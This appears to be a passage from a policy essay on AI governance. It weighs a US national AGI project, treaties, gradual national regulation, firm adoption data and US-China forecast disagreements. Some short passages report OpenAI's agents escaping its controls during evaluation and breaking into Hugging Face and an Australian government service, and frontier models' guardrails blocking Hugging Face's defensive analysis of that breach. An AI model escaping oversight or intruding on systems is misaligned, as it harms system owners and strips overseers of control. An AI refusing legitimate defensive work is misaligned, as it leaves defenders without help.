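Another possibility is a joint project among allies, which Aschenbrenner would model on the Quebec Agreement of 1943. In that agreement, Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against anyone without each other's consent. For AI, he would include Britain and other NATO members, Japan and South Korea. This would reduce the number of competing teams and bring most of the chip supply chain into one group. The partners could also restrain Washington, but only if it needed their consent in practice.

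Some people have proposed a single international project that includes rivals. It would remove the main reason to race, which is the fear that the other side will build AGI first. But scientists from each country would learn how to build the system, so if the partnership broke down, either side could continue at home and would need little time to finish. Xi Jinping has said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He was promoting open-source AI and help for developing countries, not a joint AGI project.

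People who want to secure a lead in AI first have also moved towards agreements, without giving up that goal. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". His 2026 plan for a slowdown added talks with Beijing but kept chip controls.

People can also reject a national project without relying on a treaty. Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks proposed deterrence by sabotage, and TechCrunch's *Eric Schmidt argues against a Manhattan Project for AGI* reports that they advised the United States not to start a national project.

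### Whether a national project would help or provoke

A national project could make a later agreement easier in some ways. Washington could stop one merged laboratory more easily than several competing ones, and it would already have records of where the chips were. Better security would also make it harder for China to catch up by copying during a pause. And China would have more reason to accept limits if it expected to lose.

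Katzke and Futerman think the project would cause a crisis before anyone could make that deal. Superintelligence might take away a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so *Please Don't Win the AI Race* compares it with a device that could shoot down every Soviet missile. If the United States had started building one during the Cold War, the Soviet Union would have had to act before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman also cite an AI-race war game in which countries that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

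They consider three ways an American project might avoid a Chinese attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no race to win. China might not know how close the project was, but the data centres, electricity use and researchers involved would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, but that would require a race so close that the United States had no lead to use for safety work. Better American security wouldn't remove the danger, because if China couldn't keep up by stealing the research, it would have more reason to attack.

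Aschenbrenner can reply that China will race anyway. He expected its leaders to take notice as AI revenue grew and systems improved. If he is right, an American project would provoke China to do little that it wouldn't have done otherwise.

The available evidence doesn't clearly support him yet. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report describes a state-backed Chinese strategy of spreading open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that other countries come to depend on them. That is different from a secret crash programme to build superintelligence. The chairmen, who want a tougher policy on China, had little reason to play down such a programme, although their report has a classified annex. If China is mainly competing for customers, an American project with military aims could greatly change its priorities.

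Government control over the companies would provide most of what would help a later agreement, such as better security, chip records and the power to order a pause. Washington could get much of this through regulation, without announcing that it meant to reach superintelligence first, and it is mainly that aim that provokes other countries. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out seven ways to make an American government project less risky, but they wouldn't by themselves reassure a country that might one day be disarmed by such a project.

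### American policy on leading China

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The US government hasn't started one. Its policy is closer to preserving a general technological advantage, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish from racing to superintelligence.

The official vocabulary makes that distinction harder to see. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". When American officials talk about leading in superintelligence, they may therefore mean ordinary chatbots. A Chinese official who took the word in its technical sense could read a plan for economic leadership as a plan for military dominance.

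On 4 October, Trump put his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It is meant to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" (Mint, *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*). Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", and the task force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026).

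Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks expressed the same fear in June, warning that China was eroding the American lead, as Quaggin reported in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump said that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). In the same speech, he called the United States the world leader in AI, as The Daily Jagran reported.

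The administration is also talking to China about AI incidents and asking American companies to improve their oversight. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes the one-page accord that six companies signed in September. The accord's provisions for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits and a board committee are not legally enforceable.

This combination lacks the main safety benefit of Aschenbrenner's plan, a single project that can use its lead to take precautions. Several American companies are still competing with each other and with China, and the government has told them that being first matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams and more enmity both increase the risk when nobody knows who is ahead. The talks with China could reduce the enmity, but so far they haven't produced any limit that would let an American company slow down without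 worrying about a Chinese competitor.

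## The case for step-by-step national regulation if progress is slow

The arguments for a treaty and for a national project both assume that AI could change the balance of power within years, but many people expect its effects to take decades. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suspects that these people often expect something they call AGI very soon, but think it will only keep economic growth near 2% a year or raise it by half a percentage point, which would mean a very slow takeoff or none.

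People who hold this view can argue against a binding global agreement in four steps:

1. AI's effects spread slowly, because firms, laws and infrastructure take a long time to adapt.
2. Harms therefore appear while governments can still correct them.
3. National regulators learn from those harms and improve their rules.
4. A binding global agreement made now would fix early guesses in place and be hard to amend.

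Most of this case comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still allow for enormous change. They don't oppose regulation, and a legal review in Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes or lost jobs.

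The last step goes beyond what they wrote. They warn that any regulation can lock in categories too early, for example by labelling all of insurance or hiring "high-risk" when some tasks in those fields are harmless. The warning applies more strongly to treaties, which are harder to change. A regulator can rewrite its guidance in months, but states failed to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety even after Fukushima.

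### Capability and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often conflate. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and then, in a stage called diffusion, use spreads through society as organisations and laws change. Invention can be very fast, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to take decades.

People who expect slow progress cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. The need for safety slows progress further. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop of practice and improvement,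 but it took them over two decades because mistakes on real roads kill people.

Testing can also miss faults that appear only in use. The medical software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

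They conclude from examples like these that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that the speed of development matters much less. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system.

They also think social effects are harder to forecast than capabilities. AI companions and chatbots that feed users' delusions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI didn't happen. They write that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI technology was very accurate, but he has conceded that his predictions about its social impact were mostly in the wrong direction. A treaty drafted in 2023 might well have covered election deepfakes but not delusions. This is good evidence that early rules would rest on bad guesses,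 but it applies less to rules about capabilities, such as MIRI's limits on training.

### How quickly firms are adopting AI

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | 18% (November) | 22% (July) |
| Service firms in the New York area using AI | 40% | Over 60% |
| Manufacturers in the New York area using AI | 26% | About half |
| Firms with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up AI agents | 27% | 40% |
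| Firms reporting any effect of AI on operating earnings | About the same as in 2026 | 37% |

The national figures come from the Census Bureau. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports the Bureau's July result. The local figures come from the New York Fed, and the last two rows come from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August.

The national rise in AI use was uneven, with usage hovering between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). But firms predicted their own behaviour well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that they expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, and that the 18% of firms using AI accounted for 32% of employment because large firms adopt first.

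Older Census figures are not comparable with these. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the bureau used to ask only about AI in "producing goods or services" and widened the question to any business function in November 2025. On the old question, adoption was around 9% in mid-2025. Adoption appears to double if the two series are joined, partly because the wording changed.

Other surveys give much higher numbers. TechInformed reports the 18% of firms alongside estimates that 41% of workers used generative AI for work and that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) attributes such disagreements more to survey design than to economics.

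A rough extrapolation of the Census trend assumes that adoption follows an S-shaped logistic curve, in which the ratio of firms that use AI to firms that don't grows at a constant rate. Adoption rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, which means the ratio grew at about 46% a year. At that rate, half of firms would use AI by the end of 2029 and 90% by late 2035. Two data points can't support a precise forecast, but this would be faster than electrification and still slow enough for several rounds of rule-making.

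Use is also shallow. The New York Fed found that at most firms that have adopted AI, only a small share of workers use it much, and McKinsey's earnings figure stayed flat while large firms were rolling out agents. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a similar gap from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* compares the pace of adoption to that of personal computers in the 1980s, but Narayanan and Kapoor think AI adoption could be slower once hours of use are counted.

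AI capabilities improved much faster over the same months. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* mentions 722 manuscripts in which OpenAI claims to solve 377 open questions in mathematics, but its columnist complains that his or her bank still can't make a chatbot that sorts out a failed transfer. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI #196* that, by late November, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

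The split between capability and diffusion has held up well for ordinary businesses, but the jump in OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents suggests that AI companies are an exception. The software loop runs inside these companies, so slow adoption by banks is very weak evidence about it. This is the main objection in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which predicts a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, ending in models that can do things Narayanan and Kapoor judge AI can't do.

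### The Collingridge dilemma

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a problem for anyone regulating a new technology. Nobody can predict the technology's social effects early on, when it is still easy to change. By the time the effects are visible, people have often built so much around the technology that it is hard to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates this as a conflict between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control.

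Collingridge favored decisions that people could easily reverse if they proved wrong, rather than better forecasting. Step-by-step regulation follows the same idea. Whether it works depends on how far the technology spreads between the first clear harm and the first effective rule.

Suppose regulators notice a harmful use of AI when 5% of firms have adopted it, and need three years to investigate, legislate and enforce. The table uses the logistic curve from the Census figures, first unchanged and then with faster adoption.

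| Speed of adoption | Firms using it when the rule takes effect |
|---|---|
| Current Census trend | 14% |
| Twice as fast | 33% |
| Four times as fast | 83% |

At the current pace, the rule takes effect while most firms can still avoid the harmful practice, whereas at four times that pace it has to undo something most of the economy already relies on. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes Collingridge's dilemma worse because it develops in quick rounds, is hard to inspect, spreads across sectors and can cause cascading failures. Only the first of these is about speed, so slow adoption wouldn't remove the other three.

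Governments also may not use the time that slow progress gives them. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a success, the trading curbs that regulators introduced after automated trading apparently contributed to the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. They contrast it with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow. In Thompson's summary, they see early safety chaos as historically normal until regulation catches up, as in American coal mining and meatpacking. Cars spread slowly enough for regulators to learn, but it still took half a century for Congress to create federal safety standards in 1966, when crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year.

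### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. They oppose nonproliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military force, and it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. According to the paper, AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the core methods are public and rivals match the best models within months. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach, governments would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may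 publish.

MIRI accepts nearly the same facts, which is why its draft treaty restricts research as well as computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor see that kind of escalation as a reason not to begin such restrictions. They overstate the difference from uranium, since chips are a bottleneck for the largest training runs, but they are right that the bottleneck eases every year.

They also think nonproliferation makes failures worse. If many products run on a few approved models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defenders may also lose access to tools that attackers still have. This happened on a small scale in July, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, but their safety guardrails blocked the work, so it used GLM, a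 Chinese model.

Their own proposals include:

- **Cybersecurity:** rewards for people who report software flaws, and AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals and power grids.
- **Biosecurity:** screening orders for synthetic DNA, and tracking access to dangerous materials.
- **Information:** early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Wide access:** open models, and several competing regulators instead of one.

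They expect the first three to help no matter what AI turns out to be. They cautiously recommend wide access for now, though they concede that it could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Slow diffusion both helps and hurts this plan, because it protects jobs but leaves weak institutions open to attack. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before doing harm. A hospital, however, is not protected until it has installed its defences. If open models reach a dangerous level of hacking ability six months after the best closed ones, a hospital that starts installing protection when the closed models reach that level and takes two years to finish is exposed for 18 months.

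They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. MIRI's halt would do the first two. A treaty ratified by the Senate wouldn't bypass normal lawmaking, but a deal made by a president alone might. So by their standard, slower ratification would be better than the quick informal agreements that people with short timelines prefer.

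They admit that the United States is bad at the normal policymaking that resilience needs. By May 2026, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

### How revision has worked so far

The European Union's AI Act shows how slow ordinary regulation can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and its duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law took effect that postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties for uses such as hiring will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the proposal,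 which is longer than Guest's central estimate for negotiating a treaty.

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. Companies had also lobbied for it, and in July 2025 the heads of dozens of large European firms asked for a two-year pause. Both reasons probably contributed, but the delay wasn't a case of learning from results, because no company had yet had to comply. The same amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, from December 2026. That is a better example of learning, since the harm had already appeared and the original Act hadn't dealt with it properly.

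In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from large models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that he and several members of Congress objected that it addressed future risks nobody had observed. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. SB 53 imposes weaker duties than SB 1047 would have, but it gives lawmakers a source of evidence they didn't have before.

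New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, ended up close to California's law after the governor negotiated changes with the legislature. Matching rules are easier for companies to follow, but New York settled its version before California had a year of incident reports to learn from. Illinois instead has a law on audits, which could be more informative. If auditors there find problems that developers elsewhere never reported, other states will have a reason to stop relying on self-reporting.

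A regulator learns when it changes a rule because of what happened while the rule was in force. By that standard, these cases don't yet show regulators learning much about advanced AI. They show that governments can revise rules quickly when companies or governors want them to, and most of the large changes delayed or weakened the rules. The incident reports and audits could help regulators learn more in the next few years.

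### Harms that national rules can't correct

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a country with lax safety rules to suffer most of the resulting accidents itself, so they see no obvious reason for countries to race to the bottom. Their comparison is with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But the fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders. They exclude cyberattacks on foreign countries from the argument because they class those as misuse, but the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents were accidents with the effects of cyberattacks. One reached an Australian government service, and Australia's own rules for deploying AI could have done little to prevent it.

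The July attack also weakens the claim that risk comes from deployment. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents when they escaped its controls, as Kahn (2026) describes in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*. Regulators who watch only how customers use AI would have had nothing to inspect. If progress is slow, regulators can close this gap by covering testing and internal use, but they would then be regulating development, which Narayanan and Kapoor mostly want to avoid, apart from requirements such as transparency.

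Companies might also move to countries with weaker rules. A government with a large market can limit this by applying its rules to everything sold there. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, and few developers would give up that many customers. This approach works badly for models that a company uses only internally or that anyone can download from abroad.

Trial and error also requires that people survive the errors. If the AI transformation takes 20 years and each year carries a 0.5% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, the total risk is about 10%. A slow pace reduces that total only if people use the time to lower the yearly risk.

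Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that 0.5%, since there are no past cases or reliable models from which to estimate it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further observations ruled out an impact. Observing an asteroid doesn't make it more likely to hit, whereas some of the most informative evidence about AI comes from building a stronger system and seeing what it does. Their preference for evidence is therefore much less sensible when an experiment could cause the harm than when it is safe.

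### Slow progress also gives a treaty time

If takeoff lasts decades, the arguments that a treaty is urgent and that it would come too late both fail. Guest's estimates imply that states which negotiate seriously would almost certainly sign within a 15-year response window. Even if inspections took as long to set up as they did for nuclear safeguards, there would be time to negotiate the treaty and set them up within that window.

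Someone who expects slow progress can still argue that a treaty isn't needed, or that a later one would be better. The strength of this case for waiting depends on how easily states could correct a bad treaty. Suppose that talks take four years, and that a treaty begun now has a 30% chance of containing the right rules, while one begun in five years has a 70% chance because governments will know more. Either treaty would be in time if progress is slow, but only the one begun now would be if progress is fast. Where the table allows for repairs, they are possible only if progress is slow and are equally likely for either treaty.

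| Can states fix a bad treaty later? | Waiting is better if the chance of slow progress is |
|---|---|
| No | Above 43% |
| Half the time | Above 60% |
| Nine times in ten | Above 88% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the case for waiting depends on whether treaties can be amended. If early guesses written into a treaty can't be corrected later, even someone unsure about the pace of AI should wait. If states can nearly always amend treaties, waiting makes sense only for people who are very confident that progress will be slow. There are precedents for both, since states failed to amend the nuclear safety convention but soon tightened the Montreal Protocol.

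But slow progress has a political drawback for treaty supporters. Guest thought a strict agreement would almost certainly need a moment of serious alarm. If AI's harms arrive gradually and regulators deal with many of them, governments may have time to negotiate a halt but never want one. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, would welcome that outcome, since he thinks talk of rogue superintelligence misdirects public concern.

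### International agreements that suit slow progress

Narayanan and Kapoor list international cooperation among the "no regret" measures that would help however AI develops. Agreements that fit their view would help national regulators learn faster and would be easy to change.

Information sharing is the clearest example. Suppose one kind of serious failure happens about once a decade in each of ten countries. A regulator that hears only about failures at home waits ten years on average for the first one, while a regulator that hears about all of them waits one year. For this to work, the countries need compatible definitions of an incident, and companies have to report incidents to somebody, but the countries' laws don't have to be identical.

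Common technical standards could work similarly. Under the 1944 convention on civil aviation, states keep revising the detailed safety standards without renegotiating the treaty, and a country that can't follow one has to tell the others how its rules differ. For AI, countries could agree on how to test a model for hacking ability and accept each other's results, while each decided for itself what to do about a model that failed.

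A few narrow international prohibitions could accompany national regulation. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* opposes a treaty banning superintelligence and argues instead for government standards, testing and approval of the more powerful systems. But it also calls for a clear international statement that using AI to design deadly viruses is unacceptable.

Some resilience measures work less well if only some countries adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor count the screening of synthetic DNA orders among their main defences against biological attacks, but a buyer whose order fails the check in one country can try a supplier in another. A statement alone wouldn't stop that, but a shared minimum standard for screening would. The standard could be binding without limiting AI, and it would be worth having even if AI never improved again.

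## When states disagree about how soon advanced AI will come

Each argument so far assumes a single forecast, but the governments that would sign an agreement may disagree about what to expect. One government might expect superintelligence within three years while another expects decades of useful, ordinary products.

### How different forecasts block a deal

A state that expects advanced AI to come late sees very little benefit in an agreement to offset the losses, which are certain. Suppose two states are considering a joint limit on training. Each would lose 9 units over three years in lost products. The limit would also halve the harm from superintelligence, which would otherwise be 100 units to each state if anyone built it in that time. State A puts the chance of superintelligence within three years at 50%, so it expects the limit to save it 25 units and wants to sign. State B puts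 the chance at 5%, expects to save only 2.5 units, and refuses. B would sign only if its estimate rose above 18%.

One state could try to persuade another that its forecast is right, but the other may suspect a bargaining tactic. A state that is behind would like the leader to stop, and a leader would like its pursuers to stop, so both have a reason to exaggerate the danger. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese tabloid Global Times wrote that his proposal looked reasonable but hid an agenda against China's AI industry, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of Newsweek's reporting. The suspicion had some basis, since Amodei's plan kept the controls on selling chips to China. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made the same point more mildly in Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national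 security risks*, saying that China worries about others using "security" to restrict its technology. Trump has similar suspicions about China, which he accused of fuelling American opposition to data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026).

A government's warning is good evidence of what it believes only if it would be unlikely to give the warning without believing it. Speeches fail that test because a government gives up almost nothing by making them. It would be much more convincing if it held back its own developers first.

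If A convinces B, B may become a competitor instead of a treaty partner. Suppose a crash programme would cost B 30 units and give it superintelligence worth 100, if superintelligence is possible. If B thinks the chance of that is 5%, the programme is a waste of money, but above 30% it looks worthwhile. With these numbers, B is worried enough to accept a limit but not tempted to race when its estimate is between 18% and 30%. A cheap enough programme or a costly enough limit would remove that range.

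Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had this danger in mind in December 2025 when he said he was thankful that China didn't seem "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes him as worrying that a country that comes to this view late has to give up more to catch up, which could be very dangerous.

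### A promise one state might sell cheaply

Disagreement can also make a deal easier, for the same reason it lets people make bets. Instead of a joint limit, state A might ask state B for a one-sided promise not to build superintelligence for three years. Suppose B would gain 100 units by building it, and A would lose 100 if B did.

B thinks there is a 95% chance that the promise forbids something impossible, so it expects to give up only 5 units by making it. A values the promise at 50 units, so any payment between 5 and 50 leaves both states better off by their own forecasts. If A pays 30, B expects a net gain of 25 and A expects a net gain of 20.

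If B shared A's forecast, it would want at least 50 units for the promise, which is the most A would pay. So all the profit in this example comes from the disagreement. B might accept still less if it is well behind, since it may doubt that it could build superintelligence in time even if someone else could.

The trade is harder to make in practice:

| Terms | Least B would accept | Most A would pay |
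|---|---|---|
| The promise alone | 5 | 50 |
| The promise with inspections, which cost B 15 and A 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Inspections, plus limits that cost B's ordinary AI companies 25 | 45 | 40 |
| Inspections without those limits, after B's estimate rises to 30% | 45 | 40 |

A can't save the money by skipping inspections. If A's forecast is right, B will discover within three years that it sold something worth 100 units for 30, and will want to break its promise. So A needs inspectors in place from the start, and B has to let them see its data centres even though it thinks there is nothing for them to find.

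An agreement not to build superintelligence would also restrict ordinary AI, because inspectors can't observe what a developer intends to build. They can only check things like chips and large training runs, which companies also need for translation software and factory robots. A high limit on computing power would spare most of those companies, but better algorithms would gradually let a dangerous project fit under it. A state that sees AI mainly as a way to grow its economy will care most about the restrictions on ordinary AI, and it is also likely to think it gives up little by promising not to build superintelligence.

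B may also change its mind when it sees how much A will pay. If A offers 30 units for the promise with inspections, B should accept as long as it puts the chance that superintelligence is near below 15%. The offer itself would raise B's estimate from 5% to above 15% if B thought A was more than about 3.4 times as likely to make it when superintelligence is near as when it isn't. The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a more general result in 1982: rational traders who start from the same assumptions can't all expect to profit by trading on private information, because each one's willingness to trade reveals some of what it knows. States that disagree for reasons other than private information, such as different theories of how technology spreads, can still trade.

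A can reduce this problem by offering something that it can easily give up but that B values highly. A state doesn't have to fear superintelligence much to make such a concession, so B can infer little about A's forecast from the offer.

### What Beijing has said and planned

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down, it can't unless China does, China won't, and so America can't. This argument depends on what China's government thinks, and specialists disagree about that.

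China's main AI policy is about adoption. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*, the State Council issued "AI Plus", a directive to spread AI through every sector of the economy, in August 2025. It set adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* that the directive doesn't mention AGI. He said the government understands AGI's importance but puts more emphasis on getting people to use AI.

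The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, calling on China to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, and Qian thinks it could safely be read that way when Beijing used it in 2017. But the new plan treats general-purpose models as a separate subject, so that reading no longer fits. The plan's executive summary, however, does not mention AGI.

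Officials have also talked about losing control of AI. In 2025 China's cyberspace regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps, copy itself and compete with humanity for control, as Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports. In its 2026 update, the regulator said AI was increasingly capable of deception. In July 2026 Xi said AI should always stay under human control, and then criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security. He repeated the point about human control to Trump in Shenzhen, according to the state news agency Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

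In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI's threats to Communist Party rule. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. The newspaper describes it as a warning about runaway AI, while Vesti.bg stresses the danger that hostile forces will use foreign models to spread harmful messages in China. The difference matters for a treaty because a government that fears runaway AI has a reason to limit everyone's models, including its own, while one that fears foreign models has a reason to build stronger ones.

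On 16 November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the Qiushi article didn't call for slowing AI down, and some readers think it may represent only the journal's own view.

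### Whether China is pursuing AGI

In 2025 many specialists thought China was not racing towards AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) called the idea of a US-China race misleading because China's strategy favoured long-term development. That June the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of an AGI effort directed by China's leaders, according to *PLA Daily translation*. He also said he couldn't see into China's defence sector, where a secret programme would most likely be.

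The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argued the opposite in October 2025. It said Beijing wants both AGI and adoption, and doesn't think it has to choose between them. It quoted Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. After Chinese companies released the strong models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 in 2026, an article in The Wire China said it was a misconception to treat Beijing's focus on deployment as proof that China wasn't AGI-pilled.

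Sceptics and believers often read the same statement differently. In the debate in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, the sceptic cites Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", and the believer dismisses this as diplomatic talk meant to avoid alarming Americans.

Qian's account explains much of the disagreement. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and finds that many Chinese scientists define AGI differently. They think human-level intelligence has to learn by acting in the physical world, so they expect it to need robots as well as software, and to take much longer. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session Xi chaired. A Chinese official could therefore give a later date for AGI than an American does, even if both expect the same progress in software.

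Chinese companies are also doing what Americans would call the beginnings of recursive self-improvement. Qian reports that MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai said its system had found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither described this work as a path to AGI. People who judge China's intentions by how often its officials use the term "AGI" could easily miss a real effort.

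Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that China takes this approach partly out of necessity, because export controls make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American computing power. If so, the companies' emphasis on cheap, widely used models is weaker evidence of how soon they expect advanced AI than it seems, and it could change if they got more chips.

The public evidence does not show that China is either running a crash programme to build AGI or indifferent to it. Beijing wants to catch up first, and some engineers at China's leading laboratories told Mint that an existential threat seems distant because their models still trail American ones. China therefore looks more like state B than state A, though the statements of late 2026 suggest its estimate may be rising.

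### What Washington says and does

The US government officially calls the technology "super intelligence," but the name doesn't show that it expects superintelligence soon. Trump said he preferred the name because "Artificial means it's fake, and it's not fake," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, as Mint reported, but didn't adopt it.

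Trump has sometimes sounded more worried. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said on 20 November, when he announced joint guardrails with Xi. KJZZ reports that at the same briefing he promised to keep pushing for data centres in the United States and to penalise American companies that try to build them abroad. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres.

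A government might well build data centres and restrict its rival's access to chips because it expects superintelligence within three years, or because it sees AI as the most important industry of the next 30 years, so officials' forecasts can't be inferred from these policies. The Straits Times reports that Bessent defended the American lead by citing a present danger, arguing that it protects against Chinese models that people already use in cyberattacks.

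The US government's actions on safety suggest that it expects advanced AI to come late, or at least that it is not very alarmed. The accord with AI companies is voluntary. Over the summer, parts of the administration came to support a federal framework for releasing advanced models, but the Los Angeles Times describes that framework as loose. In September, Trump's advisers were still divided over whether to negotiate with China at all. Senior people at American AI companies expect much faster change than these policies suggest the government does, so the disagreement within the United States may be larger than the one between the US and Chinese governments.

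The Wire China reports that the Biden administration built its chip export controls, and a rule limiting access to American technology worldwide, partly to secure a lead over China in AGI. If the sceptics are right that China wasn't racing to build AGI in those years, these policies rested partly on a mistaken belief about a rival. The controls then gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

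So neither government clearly resembles state A. A state can trade a promise that requires little sacrifice only if another government will offer something in return, and no government has yet acted as if it would give up much to delay superintelligence.

### Middle powers

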